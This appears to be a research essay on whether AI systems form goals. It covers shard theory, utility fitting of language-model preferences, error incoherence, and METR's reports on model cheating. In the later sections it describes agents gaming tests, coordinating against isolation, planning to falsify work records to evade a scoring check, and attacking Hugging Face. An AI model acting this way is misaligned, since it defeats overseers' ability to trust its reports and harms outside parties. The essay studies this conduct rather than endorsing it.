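Yudkowsky and Soares argue more broadly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks teaches it to behave as if it wants things, because getting round obstacles is useful in almost every task. In one of their examples, a 2024 security test, the target computer failed to start, and OpenAI's o1 found a way to restart it and obtain the secret it was looking for. The model persisted in reaching an objective, but a habit of persistence that serves whichever motive is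 active would produce the same behaviour. We therefore can't tell from this example whether such motives will merge.

### Larger parts with larger goals

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo complained in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis. He thought it mostly restated a common assumption in machine learning, that a neural network is just a set of rules of thumb. In his view, a more useful version would explain how small rules combine into larger parts that pursue goals, and how those parts combine into still more goal-directed ones. He traced the idea to Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*.

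Ngo objected in particular to Pope and Turner's estimate that most shards optimise only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does. Bargains between shards become more plausible if they grow as he describes. Two thermostats with different settings may heat and cool the same room all day, because neither can predict the other or agree on a temperature. Shards that can plan could bargain, but they could also deceive each other.

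Turner replied that he had once written about the question in some detail, including how a utility function might emerge from shards, but that he got stuck and burned out before getting past the basics. He also said that he had in mind rules that interlock and trigger each other, so that intelligence gradually develops out of them, and that he was not assuming networks contain only shallow rules.

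Turner turned to experiments, partly because he had not yet confirmed that real networks develop several motives that depend on the situation. In 2023 he and his colleagues studied a network trained to guide a mouse to cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how close it came to the cheese. When they altered the network's internal activity to weaken the attraction of the cheese, the mouse still headed for the corner. Turner regards this as evidence for multiple situational motives, which he calls shards. However, the network is too simple to show what would happen to shards in a mind that could reflect.

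## Language models: measured preferences and pursuit of the score

Unlike the maze network, language models readily answer questions about what they prefer, and some now work for days with little supervision. Researchers can therefore study both the preferences a model states and how it acts when its work is scored.

### Turning answers into utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function describes language models' stated preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders.

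There are 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, so they did not ask about all of them. A program kept choosing pairs that looked close in utility and involved outcomes it had rarely compared. It then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome $x$ varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The chance that the language model picks $x$ over $y$ is

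$$\Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu(x)-\mu(y), \qquad s^2 = \sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the two means, $s$ measures how much the answers vary, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If a horse has a mean of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the horse 84% of the time.

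Some utility function fits even the machine that always turns left, so the existence of a fit means little by itself. This test is stricter, because the utilities can attach only to the 500 outcomes and the fit could have failed. Across 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, the fit improved with model size. In the largest models, preferences were circular, like Ruth's taste in paintings, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair.

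Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models gambles, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. In larger models, the fitted utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. This is a substantial result because the utility scale came from how consistently the models answered, and nothing in the fitting forced it to agree with the answers about gambles.

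### How much the fit shows

Some models answer "A" whichever order the options come in. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and they average over the two orders so that it counts as a 50% preference for each option. In support, they found that fitted utilities predict a model's other choices much better after the averaging.

But the format cannot distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, like Ruth's between the egg and the album, because a model with either would choose each option 50% of the time. Researchers could tell the two apart by adding a small bonus to one option and asking again, since this should make only an indifferent model favour that option consistently. Without such a test, the study's finding that larger models are more decisive is only indirect evidence that their preferences are complete.

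The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options or put a long software problem first. These checks vary how the question is presented, so they do not show that a model would act to bring about the outcome it chooses in its answers.

One experiment comes closer to this by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many options, but the utilities still don't explain many of the answers. The choices were also hypothetical, so the experiment did not test how the models would act.

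The study's best-known figures need more caution than the general fit. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it may deny any such preference if somebody asks directly. They reached this figure by fitting a curve to the utility of $N$ lives in each country,

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b,$$

and finding the numbers at which the curves are level. If $a$ is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 between the two values of $b$ gives a rate of ten to one, and a difference of 1.6 gives only five to one. A modest error in the utilities therefore becomes a large error in the exchange rate.

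Another result is in some tension with the idea that larger models become harder to exploit. The researchers asked models to choose between 1,000 dollars now and a larger sum later. The larger the model, the more closely its answers followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum loses value quickly over the first months of delay and then more slowly. Suppose that a sum $t$ months away keeps $1/(1+0.2t)$ of its value. An agent with this curve prefers 1,500 dollars in fifteen months, which it values at 375 dollars today, to 1,000 dollars in twelve months, which it values at about 294. A year later it prefers the 1,000 dollars, which are now due, because it values the 1,500 at only about 938. A dealer could charge it a dollar to swap the promise of 1,000 dollars for the promise of 1,500, and another dollar a year later to swap back.

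Nobody has tried this money pump on GPT-4o, and the model does not live through the year between the two offers. But the example shows that an agent can rank outcomes consistently on any one day and still lose money over time.

### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

If a model had a settled aim that its designers did not intend, its failures should point in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far they do. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and split its error into two parts:

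$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always says 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that says 7 half the time and 13 half the time also has a squared error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error is variance. For multiple-choice questions the researchers used a version of this calculation that works on probabilities, and for programming tasks they used a record of which tests the code passed. They add up variance and error over a set of questions, then divide total variance by total error.

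The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest, although that second trend was noisy.

Longer reasoning might be a sign of harder questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle that paper's conclusion, and its main example is the sorting of questions by reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues accept that this sorting selects for difficulty, so they also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer answers were much more incoherent but about equally accurate. Question difficulty therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but the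 comparison does not show that longer reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may reason for longer when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

A larger dispute concerns what a share of the error can show about goals. In a blog summary, Hägele and colleagues wrote that failures become increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than "systematic misalignment". RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, though it hardly ever errs. He asked why that should reassure anyone about its goals. An invented pair of models shows the same problem:

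| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Large model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The large model varies half as much as the small one but has more than twice the error-incoherence. Error-incoherence describes what kind of mistakes remain, and a model can score high on it by becoming more reliable.

RobertM added that a rock would count as perfectly coherent, because it always gives the same output. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until somebody specifies a training objective to compare it with. He also rejected the claim that the paper assumes away AI systems that scheme against their designers. Such a system, he argued, would reliably produce an outcome people did not want, so its failures would be mostly bias.

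That reply works if the scheme succeeds. But an agent can pursue a fixed aim by different means each time, with mixed success, and its outcomes would then vary. The experiments measure outcomes on tasks such as science questions and software repairs, and they offer little way to tell whether an agent's aim was inconsistent or only its attempts were.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence: a language model moves from state to state as it writes, and very few systems that do this act as optimisers of a fixed objective. This is true, but training can find rare systems, such as the few that play good chess. Their remark that errors accumulate when nothing corrects them is more useful. Averaging the answers of $E$ separate attempts divided the variance by $E$ and left the bias unchanged, so ten attempts would reduce the large model's error-incoherence in the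 table from 50% to about 9%. They note, however, that an agent acting in the world usually cannot go back and try again.

A commenter on RobertM's post gave a different reason to doubt that growing minds turn into optimisers of one goal. As an infant, he had perhaps five actions and used them fairly well to get food when hungry and sleep when tired. As an adult, he has taken up interests that he never connected with the rest of his life, and he thinks he misses far more opportunities than he did as an infant.

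These findings are only weak evidence against the view that models pursue scores. Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their tasks were sound. They worry that when a training objective differs from what designers intended, the difference will come to cause most of a model's errors as the model becomes more capable. They conclude that their findings make research on such objectives more important.

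### A result that depends on what counts as cheating

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, encountered the problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In some tasks, Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, such as extracting hidden material that revealed the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

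| How METR counts attempts to cheat | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The top row estimates how well Sol does what the testers asked, and the bottom row estimates how well it gets a pass by any means. Those two figures would also differ for evaluation-child and value-child, but only because one boy aims at the rating. We cannot tell from Sol's figures what it was aiming at. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat, so Sol may sometimes have misread what the testers would allow.

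### The agents that studied their scorer

An incident the following month provides much more evidence, because investigators could read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and return a secret string as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for other ways to pass.

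METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were of Sol.

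Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task without breaking into the program. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a second check would examine the record of their work and disqualify them. The group therefore spent days looking for ways to fool that check, such as falsifying the record. OpenAI had not implemented such a check, and according to METR, an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the string.

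The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, rather than steal answers. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer or its code, and 89 showed an interest in solutions or records of other agents' work. Understanding the scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60 of them.

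These numbers are rough, because copies of Sol sorted the agents' motives and the investigators did not have time to check the results in detail. The investigators also examined only agents that had used the message board, so the numbers don't measure how common such motives were among the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched.

The incident also shows that error-incoherence would be a poor measure of this kind of behaviour. The agents tried many methods, most of which failed, and several wrecked their own runs. Their outcomes would look scattered even though their aim hardly varied. The group also had some of the correction that Hägele and colleagues thought an agent in the world would lack, since when one agent announced a false pattern in the system's behaviour, others soon refuted it.

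### Aim, habit or misunderstanding

The simplest reading is that training taught these agents to want a high score. The episode of the imaginary check supports this. The agents acted on a detailed belief about what the scorer would do, and kept acting on it although they had never seen the check run. If they had only a crude habit of submitting whatever might pass, they would have submitted the string at once.

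However, the agents were not simply maximising their own scores, since they repeatedly risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could only help others. Many believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. One that still had a very large budget agreed, after some pressure, to end its run early, and reasoned that its "own utility" might already be near zero. To call this agent a grader-optimiser, we would have to say it cared about the scores of agents in general. Another explanation is that training had rewarded cooperation. A researcher told METR that the agents had sometimes been trained to collaborate.

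Some evidence also supports explaining the behaviour as a habit. OpenAI reported that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The agents also went to great lengths to alter the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer that read the full record would have seen both. An agent that carefully calculated how to fool the scorer should have taken this into account. METR suggests that the agents may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it, but says they may also have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

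Confusion about the task is a weaker explanation. The agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and METR found none that concluded the attack was part of it. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. But some agents may have treated requests from their peers as instructions. The original instructions also presented the ban on other methods partly as a scoring rule, stating that other approaches would fail, so an agent could have taken this as information about the scorer rather than about what people wanted.

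### Changing one thing at a time

The three readings make different predictions if researchers change the scorer, the instructions or the agent's beliefs separately.

| What researchers change | Agent that wants the score | Agent with a trained habit | Agent that misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| They explain that an honest report of failure is what they want, though the agent knows it will score zero | Keeps trying to pass | Keeps trying familiar tricks | Reports failure |
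| The agent learns that nothing will score this run | Loses interest in scorers | Keeps looking for one | Does the task as it understands it |
| A familiar trick now lowers the score, and the agent knows this | Drops the trick | Often repeats it | Uses it only if it thinks the task allows it |

The second change is hard to make convincingly. METR noticed that Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment, so Sol might not believe a notice that nobody was scoring it.

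A better version of the experiment could build on the imaginary check, which the agents learned about by reading a paper. Researchers could let agents find one of two versions of such a paper, identical except that only one describes a check of the record. Suppose 60 of 100 agents try to falsify their records after reading about the check, and 5 of 100 do so after reading the other version. Their conduct would depend on what they believe about the scorer, as we would expect if they want the score. If the figures were 60 and 55, a habit would be the better explanation. The experiment needs many runs because, as Hägele and colleagues found, the same model can behave differently each time.

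Even a clear result would leave some doubt, because training might produce a sophisticated habit, a shard that becomes active whenever a scorer is mentioned and then works out how to satisfy it. Such a shard would respond to the two papers just as a lasting aim would. In situations that do not mention scoring, the shard should be inactive, but an agent that wants scores should still look for opportunities to be scored well.

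Training history would help, but it cannot replace these tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Evidence that training had often rewarded tampering would explain where the behaviour came from, but not whether the model had learned a desire for scores or a set of tricks, since the same rewards could produce either.

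Nobody can currently run these tests on the main model. METR's investigators could not query the model, and OpenAI told them that it had deactivated it and barred its own researchers from using it.

### How the models choose

There is less evidence about how language models make their choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity, and in larger models the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the answers. The activity therefore contains information about how the model ranks outcomes, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose. Researchers tested this in the Sokoban network by altering the routes represented in its internal activity, which made it take a longer route. The equivalent test for a language model would be to increase the internal signal for the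 kayak and see whether the model starts choosing kayaks, and whether it starts making plans to get one.

Such an experiment would still not show how many options a model considers. In their written reasoning in July, the agents usually weigh only a few. One agent was about to run a risky experiment on the scorer, but called it off after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and had perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining the agent's own task. This is a rough expected-utility comparison between two options. But written reasoning may omit much of what determines a choice, and an agent that sometimes compares odds may not do so every time it acts.

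Together, the agents searched much more widely than any one of them did. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and coordinators assigned different approaches to hundreds of other agents and tried to prevent duplicated work. Wei Dai had said that a very capable AI should be compared with a society, and this group resembled one, even in its conflicts and false rumours. But it examined only approaches that some agent thought worth trying. A wider search would not have shown the agents that they could just hand in the string, because they would have judged that plan by the same mistaken belief about the scorer.
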